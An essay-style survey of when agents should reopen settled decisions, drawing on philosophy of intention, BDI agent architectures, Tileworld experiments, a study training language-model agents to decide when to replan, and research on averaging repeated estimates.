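Nefsky and Tenenbaum test Ferrero's conditions on an ordinary decision about lunch. At breakfast you decide to have an avocado burrito at Taco Hut, and at noon you walk there and order it. The second condition probably fails, because by noon you can better judge what you would enjoy. The fourth may fail too, since you often change your mind about lunch. Yet you are obviously acting autonomously. It also wouldn't be wrong to reconsider on the way and choose somewhere healthier, since thinking about lunch as you walk may be no worse a use of your mind than humming a song.

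Ferrero's later rule avoids the humming objection because it applies only to agents who think their deliberative resources are scarce. He also allows that people often act on habits that bypass their judgement, and that this is acceptable when they don't mind whether they use it at that moment. Choosing lunch may be such a case, though signing a contract isn't. These replies work, but they narrow the theory, so that it explains Ruth's choice better than most choices about lunch.

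Nefsky and Tenenbaum also think that acting on a decision is usually unlike taking an expert's advice, although Ferrero's account makes the two look alike. The comparison does fit one of their examples, in which someone decides to take up tai chi and is immediately knocked unconscious by a baseball. She later remembers the decision but none of her reasons, and signs up anyway. Normally, though, the original intention persists until the person acts on it.

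One argument is that there is no puzzle about how a past decision can guide you without manipulating you. If you decide to get a burrito and later order it, you are the same person throughout, so you are carrying out your own decision. Your earlier self can look like a manipulator only if you treat it as a different agent. Walking to the library also takes time, and nobody thinks you need a special reason to keep following the intention you set out with.

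*The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero 2022) argues that continuing to exist as one agent is not enough. People can think and act only in the present, and as time passes they can become estranged from their past selves. To avoid this, a person's earlier and later selves must share a practical standpoint, much as the third condition requires. Nefsky and Tenenbaum agree that someone who acts on values she has since given up is not acting autonomously, so neither side would want Ruth to choose the river flat for nightlife she no longer cares about.

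They are right that Ruth's decision is hers without any special reason to make it so. But this doesn't settle whether she should rely on it. If she chose in a panic on Sunday, the decision was still hers, and she might freely follow through on Wednesday and end up in the wrong flat. Ferrero's conditions are more useful as a test of when to rely on earlier thinking than as an explanation of how she can act freely.

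### Doing without future intentions

Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions about the future create no rational requirements of their own. Suppose a driver intends to turn left at a fork where both roads are equally good, then forgets or drops the intention and turns right. He reaches his destination just as well, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

A harder case involves Larry, who is choosing between being a professional footballer and a stay-at-home father. Neither life is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they differ too much to compare in that way. He decides on football and spends $200 on equipment. The next day he changes his mind and becomes a stay-at-home father, which requires a $200 instructional DVD. He seems foolish because he has wasted the first $200.

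Tenenbaum changes the story to find out why. This time Larry mishears his cousin on the phone and thinks his manager has dropped him from the team, so he reasonably gives up on football. A moment later he learns of the mistake but chooses to stay at home anyway. He seems just as foolish as before, yet he had a good reason to abandon his first intention, so he can't have broken a rule against abandoning it. Tenenbaum suspects we condemn Larry because we imagine him switching again and again, at $200 a time. That would be irrational, but a single switch need not be, just as accepting any particular drink at a party may be fine even though accepting every one is a bad idea.

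Ferrero largely agrees. His rule lets an agent replace an intention with another it considers equally well supported. If the options are still on a par after Larry has bought the equipment, sticking with football only because of the money spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy. Ferrero adds that frequent switching can waste enough effort to justify a general policy of keeping to decisions, but this doesn't make each switch irrational.

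In a short summary of his later book, *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum concludes that future-directed intentions are dispensable. Someone who is baking a cake may listen to the radio between steps, but she can't help a friend move house, because the cake would never get made. She has to stay because she is already baking, and she doesn't need a separate intention about the rest of the afternoon. Devlin Russell (2021) goes further in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, denying that intention is a mental state.

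This explanation fits Ruth's case less well, because being engaged in finding a home doesn't settle which flat she should take. Tenenbaum can say that she remembers judging the river flat to be better, and that she remains justified in this judgement as long as she retains it. If so, she may not need an intention, but she still needs a stored result from Sunday. Ferrero also traces a decision's authority to the original assessment, so on both accounts she should do the same thing on Wednesday. The accounts differ on whether a person is ever required not to reconsider a settled question. Tenenbaum mostly leaves this open, rejecting requirements based on the nature of intention itself but only briefly questioning those based on human limitations such as scarce time and information.

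Ferrero has since become more cautious about what rationality requires here. In *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, Ferrero (2014) admits to having hoped for a stronger result, but concludes that the structure of a mind rules out only the arbitrary rejection of stored attitudes. An agent may reject a stored attitude if it suspects that its memory is faulty or that it originally lacked the expertise or information to get the answer right. Any stronger case for keeping a decision has to come from practical considerations. Ruth has a good practical reason to keep hers, since she can't redo an afternoon's work in a minute.

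## When to reopen a settled decision

Ruth decided on Sunday to rent the river flat. On Wednesday, that decision is useful only if it is still a good one, and checking takes time. She could phone the landlord, look for new listings and go over her reasons again, but she would repeat most of Sunday's work. If she ignores everything that happens after Sunday, she avoids that work but will sometimes end up in the wrong flat. She needs a quick way to decide when to reconsider.

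Suppose that rethinking a decision takes an agent 60 minutes, and that a check would lead it to rethink one time in five. If the check takes 5 minutes, the check and any rethinking take 17 minutes on average. If the check takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, so the agent would do better to skip the check and rethink every time.

A check that uses little computation to decide whether to reconsider will also make mistakes. Cariani (2024) points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that if a check perfectly predicted the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. It could switch whenever the check indicated that it should reconsider.

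### The compatibility filter and its override

The 1988 architecture of Bratman and colleagues lets an agent act on partial plans and uses those plans to limit which new options the agent deliberates about. Some options are ways to fill in an existing plan, and others arise from changes in the agent's surroundings. A compatibility filter removes any option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates about the rest. For example, someone who has arranged to meet a friend at three doesn't compare reviews of films that start at three.

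The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation, so it can be crude. For instance, it might compare only times and places, and block any option that overlaps with a planned action. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

With only this filter, an agent could never drop a plan for something better. The architecture therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which an incompatible option still deserves attention. When an option meets one of them, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and deliberates between that part and the new option, though it may still keep the plan.

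An agent is cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to an incompatible option, and bold when it carries on with the plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible results with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has gone to fix a faulty display and has brought a new picture tube, expecting to find the old one burnt out.

| | Rethinking was worth the time | Rethinking was not worth the time |
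|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | Rosie sees that someone has turned the contrast down, and turns it up instead of replacing the tube | Rosie works through a complicated comparison and finds that repairing the old tube is slightly better than replacing it |
| **Bold** | Rosie ignores a spare tube on site, though a moment's thought would have shown it to be slightly better | Rosie ignores a spare tube that is worse than the one it brought |

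If comparing the tubes would have kept Rosie from more important jobs, Rosie was right to carry on and fit the slightly worse one. An observer therefore can't classify these cases just by asking whether Rosie chose the best tube.

Any setting of the override will reopen some plans needlessly or miss some better options. Suppose Rosie meets 100 alternatives to its plans in a month, and reconsidering takes 5 minutes each time. Twenty look much better than the plan at a glance, and half of those would save 20 minutes of work. The other eighty look about the same as the plan, and one in ten would save 20 minutes. Reconsidering the promising twenty takes 100 minutes and saves 200, while reconsidering the other eighty would take 400 minutes and save only 160. The best override therefore reopens the plan only for the promising twenty, even though it wastes time on ten of them and misses eight good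 options among the rest.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder, because an agent that ignores an option usually doesn't learn what it missed. It could find out by reviewing a few randomly chosen ignored options when idle.

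### How often to check a plan

An override responds only to things the agent notices, but some plans fail without any sign. For example, a supplier may close while a factory's schedule still assumes a delivery next month. The agent has to check for such failures to discover them.

Suppose a check costs $c$, a working plan fails with probability $h$ at each step, and a failed plan loses $L$ per step until the agent finds out. If the agent checks every $n$ steps, the checks cost $c/n$ per step. The plan fails between two checks with a probability of about $hn$. On average it fails about halfway between them, so the agent follows a failed plan for another $n/2$ steps. The expected loss over the whole interval is about $hn \times L \times n/2$, which is $hLn/2$ per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

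$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{hLn}{2}.$$

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, $-c/n^2 + hL/2$, is zero, which gives

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}.$$

With $c = 4$, $h = 0.02$ and $L = 4$, the best interval is $\sqrt{8/0.08}$, or ten steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks per step | Loss from failed plans per step | Total |
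|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Checking twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, adds 25% to the total. The agent can therefore use rough estimates, especially since taking the square root makes the error in the checking interval smaller than the error in the estimate. If it thinks failures are four times rarer than they are, it will check every twenty steps instead of every ten. John Young derived a similar square root in 1974 for how often a long computer job should save its state.

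The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of failure is the same at every step.
- A check always detects a failure, never gives a false alarm, and lets the agent put the plan right immediately.
- A failure causes a steady loss, not a single disaster that a later check would come too late to prevent.
- The agent learns nothing about the plan between checks.
- The plan has a long way to run, and the interval is short compared with the time a plan usually lasts, which is 50 steps here.

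(An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that a failed plan can't fail again, puts the best interval at eleven steps, but the difference in cost is tiny.)

The rule needs adjusting when a plan is nearly finished. Ten steps after the last check, there is about an 18% chance that the plan has failed, so a check avoids an expected loss of 0.73 for each remaining step. Since the check itself incurs a loss of 4, it is worthwhile only if at least six steps are left.

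The agent should also check early if something surprising happens. If the next check is five steps away, a failed plan would lose 20 by then, so an immediate check is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 20%. The agent can use this threshold to decide when to override its schedule, provided it can estimate the chance of failure without much work.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

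Martha Pollack, who helped design the 1988 architecture, and Marc Ringuette tested it in a simulation called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to keep filling the hole it has chosen.

According to Cariani, the more sophisticated of their two methods of deliberation scored each hole $h$ by dividing its points by the travelling involved:

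$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_i 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)},$$

where $a$ is the agent and each $t_i$ is a tile it needs. The override was simpler and compared only the points. It reopened deliberation if a new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin.

For example, suppose the current hole is worth 12 points and is 4 steps away, with two tiles 1 and 3 steps from it. Its score is $12/(4+2+6) = 1$. A new hole worth 20 points is 10 steps away, with tiles 5 and 10 steps from it, so its score is $20/(10+10+20) = 0.5$. With a margin of 5 points, the override makes the agent reconsider, and after deliberating it keeps going toward the current hole. With a margin of 10 points, the agent would have skipped this deliberation, but it might also ignore a nearby hole worth 20.

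In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a schedule for reconsidering. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent only after finishing what it was doing, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that the bold agents did best when the world changed slowly and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. The interval rule gives the same pattern, because a higher chance of failure shortens the best interval.

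A later, larger experiment only partly confirmed the earlier results. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer Tileworld that gave the agent more to deliberate about. The agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles of tiles, and choose between filling a hole with any tiles and using matching ones for more points. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

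More committed agents generally scored higher. Pollack found that the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed grew as the world sped up, then shrank. In a slow world, agents met few new options and had time to consider them, so filtering them out saved little. As the pace increased, agents lost more by stopping to think. At still higher speeds, they could complete only a small share of their tasks, and ignoring a good opportunity hurt their results more. The difference between the two agents was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest speed.

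Commitment never became harmful in the range Pollack tested, whereas Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents eventually did better. The two experiments compared different policies. Pollack's committed agents could override their commitment for an especially good option, but Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents were tied to their current plan. How bold an agent should be also depends on the time deliberation takes, not only on how fast the world changes. If the world changes four times as fast and reconsidering takes four times as much effort, the best interval under the interval rule stays the same.

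### Choosing the policy at run time

A designer who fixes an agent's boldness in advance has to know how fast its world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide at each moment whether to reconsider, by adapting Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The agent treats the next step of its current plan as its default action. It reconsiders only if the estimated benefit of deliberating, after allowing for the time it takes, is greater than the value of that step. In their Tileworld tests, this agent did better than agents with fixed policies. But they assumed that the agent knew the statistics of how its environment changed and that these statistics stayed the same, which are strong assumptions for an unfamiliar environment.

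The estimates also have to be very rough to be quick. Cariani describes a version in which the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than its distance from its target hole, it carries on. With an average distance of 12 and two new holes, the result is 6, so an agent five steps from its target carries on. With four new holes, the result is 3, so the agent reconsiders.

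Cariani objects that this ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. Judging by the tests, the method can still be useful, but it looks more like a rule of thumb for Tileworld than a general method of reasoning about reasoning. A designer would need a different rule for a robot that delivers parcels.

### Looking only at what is cheap to know

Cariani wants a rule that works for many tasks. One candidate would reopen a decision whenever some alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall, but working out overall desirability is most of the work of deliberation. Someone choosing between a Broadway musical she has booked and a newly announced concert where she lives might have to consider the refund, the hotel, the company and how much she likes each artist.

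Cariani proposes that the agent compare single features, and only those it can assess at almost no cost. He calls these known determinants of desirability. Write $d_i$ for the value of an option on feature $i$. An incompatible option triggers reconsideration if, for at least one such feature,

$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is a threshold for that feature. The theatregoer might reconsider because the concert is by her favourite artist, before she has thought about hotels. The comparison only involves options that answer the same question, so a good concert doesn't make her reconsider what to cook for dinner.

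In Tileworld, points and distance could both be known determinants. Pollack and Ringuette's override would then be a special case that uses only points. An agent might also have a rough model of its own preferences for deciding when to reconsider, and use its full preferences to deliberate. Some methods for explaining machine-learning systems similarly build a simple model of a complicated one.

Cariani has not yet tested the proposal in simulation, and it may have two problems. First, each extra feature gives a poor option another chance to trigger reconsideration. If a poor option has a 5% chance of passing the threshold on any one feature, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one threshold when there are ten independent features, so a designer who adds features has to raise the thresholds. Second, the rule can miss an option that is a little better in every way but not much better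 in any. That is an acceptable drawback for a check that takes little computation, but the agent would need an occasional full review to catch such options. It would need a scheduled check for hidden failures anyway.

### Habits of reconsideration

People rarely calculate whether to reconsider a decision. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman holds that they mostly rely on habits, and he sorts new information by how they ought to respond to it. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she learns that the theatre has burned down, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend something she believes is impossible. If she hears that the play is even better than she thought, she doesn't need to. The difficult cases fall in between, such as learning that the tickets cost more than she expected or that a string quartet is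 also playing that night.

Bratman argues that not reconsidering a plan can be reasonable when it results from habits that serve the person well enough over the long run. She may sometimes follow a plan that she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it. The habit can still be a good one, since rethinking takes time and she has often arranged other things around her plan. Stable plans also make a person more useful to others. A friend will be more willing to cross town for lunch with someone who doesn't cancel whenever something slightly better turns up.

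Acting on a plan can make it better to continue. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, describes this as Bratman's "snowball effect". If two projects each take ten weeks, then after four weeks on one, it needs six more and the other still needs ten. This difference concerns only the work that remains, so counting it isn't the sunk-cost fallacy. Makowski thinks Bratman pays too little attention to plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. Makowski argues that in an unstable environment, a good plan also needs plasticity, the ability to adapt to circumstances.

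A habit that is good in general may lead to a bad choice in a particular case. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this problem for people who follow moral rules because of the rules' good consequences. If breaking a promise would clearly do more good this time, keeping it looks like "rule-worship". Bratman faces a similar problem when someone's habit is to carry on but reconsidering would obviously be worth the trouble. He answers that she must then reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement, so habit settles only the cases that aren't obvious.

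### Resolutions and temptation

Temptation often gives people a reason to distrust their judgement. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton discusses resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. For example, Homer resolves to run every day, starting next Saturday, but when his alarm goes off that morning, his bed is very comfortable. Holton emphasises that temptation can change what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. If Homer reconsiders at that moment, he may sincerely conclude that one more morning in bed is better, and getting up would then go against his judgement.

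Holton concludes that it can be rational to have a tendency not to reconsider a resolution when faced with the desires it was meant to defeat. In his example, Homer has resolved to go for a morning run but wakes up wanting to stay in bed. If Homer doesn't reopen the question, his judgement doesn't change, so he isn't acting against it when he gets up. He can still remind himself of his resolution and his reasons for it. But he should be ready to reconsider if he wakes with a sprained ankle, since the resolution wasn't meant to protect him from that kind of reason.

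Frequent reconsideration is especially harmful to resolutions because a single lapse can end one. Suppose someone who has given up smoking has twenty strong cravings in a month, and has a 10% chance of deciding to smoke each time she reconsiders. She has only a 12% chance of getting through the month if she reconsiders during every craving, but a 66% chance if she reconsiders during four of them.

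A resolution doesn't justify every refusal to reconsider. Someone who resolved to stay in a job may treat each new reason to leave as a temptation. One safeguard is to wait until a craving or a bad day has passed and reconsider then, when her judgement is more reliable. Ferrero's conditions for relying on an earlier decision also support waiting, because they depend on whether she is now in a better position to deliberate than before.

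### Different standards for people and machines

Bratman's restriction on habits matters most when an agent's judgement is sound. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. It would make you ill but not kill you. You would have the money before the afternoon, so by then you would have no reason to drink. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also tests at midnight whether you can carry out the plan. You can't pass if you know that you would change your mind.

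McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who plans to drink the toxin and then does, because people with this policy get the million dollars. Bratman disagrees. He argues that by the afternoon, drinking would obviously only make you ill, and you have no reason to doubt this, so drinking because the policy is a good one would be a form of rule-worship.

Bratman conjectures that the answer may be different for someone designing an artificial planner. The designer can build in whichever general strategy has the best long-run results without having to justify each action when the time comes, and the machine can follow that strategy without having to justify it. If machines with a policy of drinking the toxin do better, she can build one that drinks it.

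The two standards often agree. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes finds it "obvious" that it should change its route. It is right 70% of the time, which saves 10 minutes, and wrong 30% of the time, which loses 30 minutes. Acting on these judgements loses 2 minutes on average, so a designer would tell the robot to ignore them. Bratman's standard for people also allows a person to ignore such judgements, because someone with that record would have good reason to distrust her judgement. The standards conflict only when the agent is right about the particular case but does better overall by having a policy of ignoring such judgements.

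The contrast is also less sharp for machines that can reason about their own instructions. Bratman was thinking of a machine that runs a strategy fixed by its designer. A language-model agent can ask why it has a rule and whether the rule makes sense this time. If it can then set the rule aside, the designer can't control what it does just by writing the rule down, and the agent faces Smart's problem much as a person does.

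### A model that learns when to replan

Many language-model agents reason before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents do better when they keep a plan for several steps, and trained a model to decide when to write a new one.

At each step, the model writes either a new plan followed by an action, or only an action, in which case it keeps the old plan. This choice is a learned counterpart of the filter override. The model makes it as part of writing its output, without a separate program, so checking whether to replan takes almost no extra computation.

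The benefit of a new plan is what Paglieri and colleagues call the planning advantage. If $c_t$ is what the model has in its context at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ its existing plan and $p_t$ a new one, the advantage is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = E\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big],$$

where $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on. The model should replan when this is greater than the cost of planning,

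$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

One theory divides the drawbacks of planning into three parts: the text the model has to generate, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans, as when an agent keeps switching between two goals and completes neither. In this theory, the instability grows as the agent plans more often and shrinks as its plans get better.

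The planning advantage differs from the value of computation because a new plan replaces the old one even if it is worse, unless the model writes the old plan out again. Replanning can therefore make an agent worse off even when the computation uses no time or other resources. Suppose the existing plan is worth 6, and a new plan has a 60% chance of being worth 8 and a 40% chance of being worth 4. The planning advantage is 0.4, whereas an agent that could compare the two plans accurately and keep the better one would gain 1.2.

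#### Planning sometimes beats planning always

Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, in two environments, without training it further. In Partially Observable Graph Search, the agent looks for a route through a network but sees only the part nearby, so it may run into dead ends. In Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft, it has to gather materials, make tools, fight and survive. They ran 100 games in each environment with the model never planning, planning at every step, or planning at longer fixed intervals.

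In both environments, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, called the "Goldilocks" zone. Planning at every step used more computation and gave worse results. In the network task, the model that always planned also retraced its steps most often, which fits the idea that frequent replanning made it unstable. Longer contexts may also have hurt results by distracting the model from important information. Further tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a text adventure environment showed the same general pattern, though the curves varied.

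The checking-interval rule can account for instability by including it in the cost of each check. In the earlier example, each check cost 4 and the best interval was ten steps. If each check also disturbs the plan, with an expected loss of 5, the total cost of each check is 9 and the best interval rises to fifteen steps.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work. It usually settled into planning every time or not at all.

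#### Training in two stages

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two stages. For the first stage, the 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps, with the interval varying from game to game. One version of the small model was trained to imitate both the plans and the actions from these games, and another was trained to imitate the actions alone. The version trained with plans progressed further in the game, and training changed its behaviour less. The plans may have made the actions easier to learn by explaining what they were for.

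In the second stage, the models learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress in Crafter. Models able to plan could also lose reward for each token they used to plan.

| First stage | Second stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never plans | Better than the untrained planner below |
| None | Chooses when to plan | Worse than never planning |
| Imitates actions only | Never plans | Worse than the trained planner below |
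| Imitates plans and actions | Chooses when to plan | Best of the four |

The model did worse when it could plan but had no examples of good planning. With examples, it learned faster and reached difficult goals more consistently. The trained small model scored about the same as the untrained large model (0.387 versus 0.379) but generated 85% fewer tokens, so the reduction in computation is more impressive than the gain in score.

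Paglieri and colleagues also used a language model to judge how the agent handled its plans. After the second stage, the agent completed 20% of its plans, up from 16% after imitation alone, and appropriately abandoned 41%, up from 35%. When they increased the penalty for planning, the agent planned less but did not play much worse. They suggest it had learned to do some of the reasoning without writing it down.

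The trained agent could also follow plans written by a person. In one game, a person told it to clear a skeleton from a cave and then seal itself in with a stone for the night, which it had not done in training. With human plans, it collected diamonds and so completed Crafter, which no agent did alone. The quality of its own plans had evidently been partly holding it back, so better timing would not have been enough.

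#### What the experiment leaves open

The four main training runs do not include a model trained to plan at a fixed interval. They show that a model can benefit from learning to plan, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right moment to plan and how much from having plans at all. A model trained to replan every eight steps, for example, might do nearly as well. The training also used one small model and one game, and the researchers say they lacked the computing power to find out how the results change with size.

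Both main environments pause while the model thinks, so delay doesn't hurt the agent's performance in these experiments. In a real-time environment, planning would take time that the agent could have spent acting, which is a reason to plan less often, but old plans would also go out of date faster and need replacing sooner. Which effect is stronger will depend on how quickly the model plans and how quickly its surroundings change.

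## Whether a second look improves the answer

Even when an agent reconsiders at a good moment, it may not get a better answer. A second look might help because the agent has learned something new, because it has thought more in total, because its two attempts contain partly different mistakes, or because a break helped it drop a poor approach.

Suppose a builder inspects a leaking roof on Monday and estimates that the repair will take 20 days. On Friday she estimates 26. If a surveyor's report arrived in between, or if she spent another two hours on the figures, she should probably use the new number. If she had the same facts and time on both days, but happened to compare the roof with different past jobs, she has no reason to prefer Friday's number and should average the two. If she spent Monday working out how to patch a roof that needs replacing, she should drop Monday's number.

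### The arithmetic of averaging

If two estimates have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2r\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{1+r}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 1, the second estimate repeats the first one's mistake and averaging them doesn't help. With a correlation of 0.8, the average has 90% of the variance of a single estimate, and with a correlation of 0.5 it has 75%. So if waiting lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by 25% instead of 10%.

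Making more estimates is a poor substitute for making them less correlated. If each of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance $\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}\,\sigma^2$, which never falls below $r\sigma^2$. Averaging a thousand estimates with a correlation of 0.8 leaves just over 80% of the variance of a single estimate, more than the 75% left by averaging two estimates with a correlation of 0.5.

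The second estimate can also be worse than the first and still be useful. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is more accurate than the first estimate as long as the second's error variance is less than about 23% larger than the first's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 70%. Averaging can't remove a mistake that affects both estimates equally, such as a builder's habit of forgetting about bad weather.

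### Guessing twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In 2014, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *Measuring the crowd within again*. The table gives the average squared errors from both studies. The percentages are calculated from these averages.

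| Study and timing | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Gain over first guess | Gain over a typical single guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% | 15% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% | 22% |
| Steegen, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% | 10% |
| Steegen, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% | 16% |

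In all four groups, second guesses were on average less accurate than first guesses, but averaging the two improved accuracy. In the replication, the gain over the first guess was 0.40 standard deviations (of the differences between the two errors) with no delay and 0.34 after three weeks.

In both studies, the average's advantage over the mean error of the two single guesses (last column) grew with delay. The gain over the first guess doubled with delay in the original study, but barely changed in the replication by Steegen and colleagues. Delay probably made people's errors less alike in the replication, but their later guesses were also less accurate, which cancelled most of the benefit. The evidence is weak because the replication recruited its two groups in different ways and the delayed group was small.

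A much larger data set comes from a Dutch casino chain, which offered €100,000 to whoever came closest to the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from three years of the competition. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. Guesses that a player made at the same moment had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging two of them reduced the squared error by 16–18%. For guesses made several weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. (The simple formula gives 10% and 25%, but the study used a different measure, the average of each player's percentage gain.) Guesses made weeks apart also fell on opposite sides of the true number more often, over 25% of the time compared with about 15% for simultaneous guesses.

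The players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. They could also talk to each other between guesses. Still, the pattern was similar in all three years and matches what the formula predicts if people gradually forget how they reached their first answer.

Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the part of the overlap that fades with forgetting halves about every eight days. At that rate, one night removes only about 8% of it, so sleeping on an estimate would do little to make the next one independent. Someone in a hurry may do better by making several quick estimates. In the casino data, averaging five guesses with a typical gap of half a day or less was at least roughly as good as averaging two guesses made more than six days apart.

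Asking another person helps even more. Suppose each guess contains random noise with a variance of 1, which changes from guess to guess, and a personal bias with a variance of 2, which doesn't. A single guess then has a variance of 3. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise, leaving 2, while averaging one guess each from two people leaves 1.5. In the casino data, the ratio of bias variance to noise variance was also about two to one, once improvement with practice was excluded. Even with unlimited guesses and very long gaps between them, a player's average could be no more accurate than the average of about two people's guesses.

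### How people make the second guess

Averaging a second guess with the first helps only if the second moves toward the truth and doesn't overshoot it by too much. If the truth is 50 and the first guess is 60, the second guess has to fall between 20 and 60. Suppose the guesser's answers vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If she guesses afresh, her second guess has an 84% chance of landing in that range. If she starts from her first guess and adjusts it up or down at random, the chance is at most 50%.

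Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 participants, some of whom had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. In most of the studies, participants estimated other people's habits and preferences, such as how many preferred politics to sports. The question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first. This helped when the right answer was extreme. For the more common moderate answers, it reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes eliminated or reversed it.

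Other ways of prompting a second guess work better. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. This improved the average, though the instructions also asked people to consider whether the first answer was too high or too low. Looking for reasons may explain the improvement, because it brings in facts that the first guess left out. Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020) quotes the abstract of a study in which people made their second estimate from the viewpoint of someone they often disagree with. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 participants, this made the average more accurate than an ordinary second guess did. A person who can't wait three weeks can therefore get some of the same independence by changing perspective.

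### Looking at the same faces again

Averaging also works for judgements that don't involve numbers. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had people judge whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed one person or two, using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Everyone did the test three times, 113 people in one session and another 83 at weekly intervals.

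| Percentage correct | One session | Weekly sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| Third attempt | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Average of a person's three answers | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Average of three people's answers | 88.5 | 88.5 |

People didn't get better with practice, so the improvement came from combining the answers. In the single session, they scored over 80% on each attempt but got only 65.5% of the pairs right on all three. Many of their mistakes were therefore one-off slips that the other two answers could correct.

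The researchers had predicted that a week's gap would increase the benefit, but they found no clear sign that it did. This may be because the correlation between a person's first two sets of answers was only slightly lower after a week, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.69 in a single session. If those were correlations between errors, then by the formula the average would keep 82.5% of the variance after a week and 84.5% in a single session, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Forgetting may matter less here than in the casino because the viewer sees the same photographs, with the same misleading features, each time.

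People who did all three rounds in one sitting, however, became increasingly inclined to answer "same", and their accuracy on pairs showing different people fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. With weekly sessions, it fell only from 77.3% to 74.6%. A customs officer who rechecks a passport at the end of a long shift might also wrongly accept the photo as a match, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Breaks from a problem

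Someone stuck on a puzzle, unlike someone guessing a number, can't benefit from averaging two failed attempts. Psychologists call it incubation when someone sets a problem aside and returns to it later. In a typical experiment, one group stops partway through a problem to do something else and then resumes, while a control group works without a break. If both groups spend the same time on the problem, extra work can't explain a difference between them.

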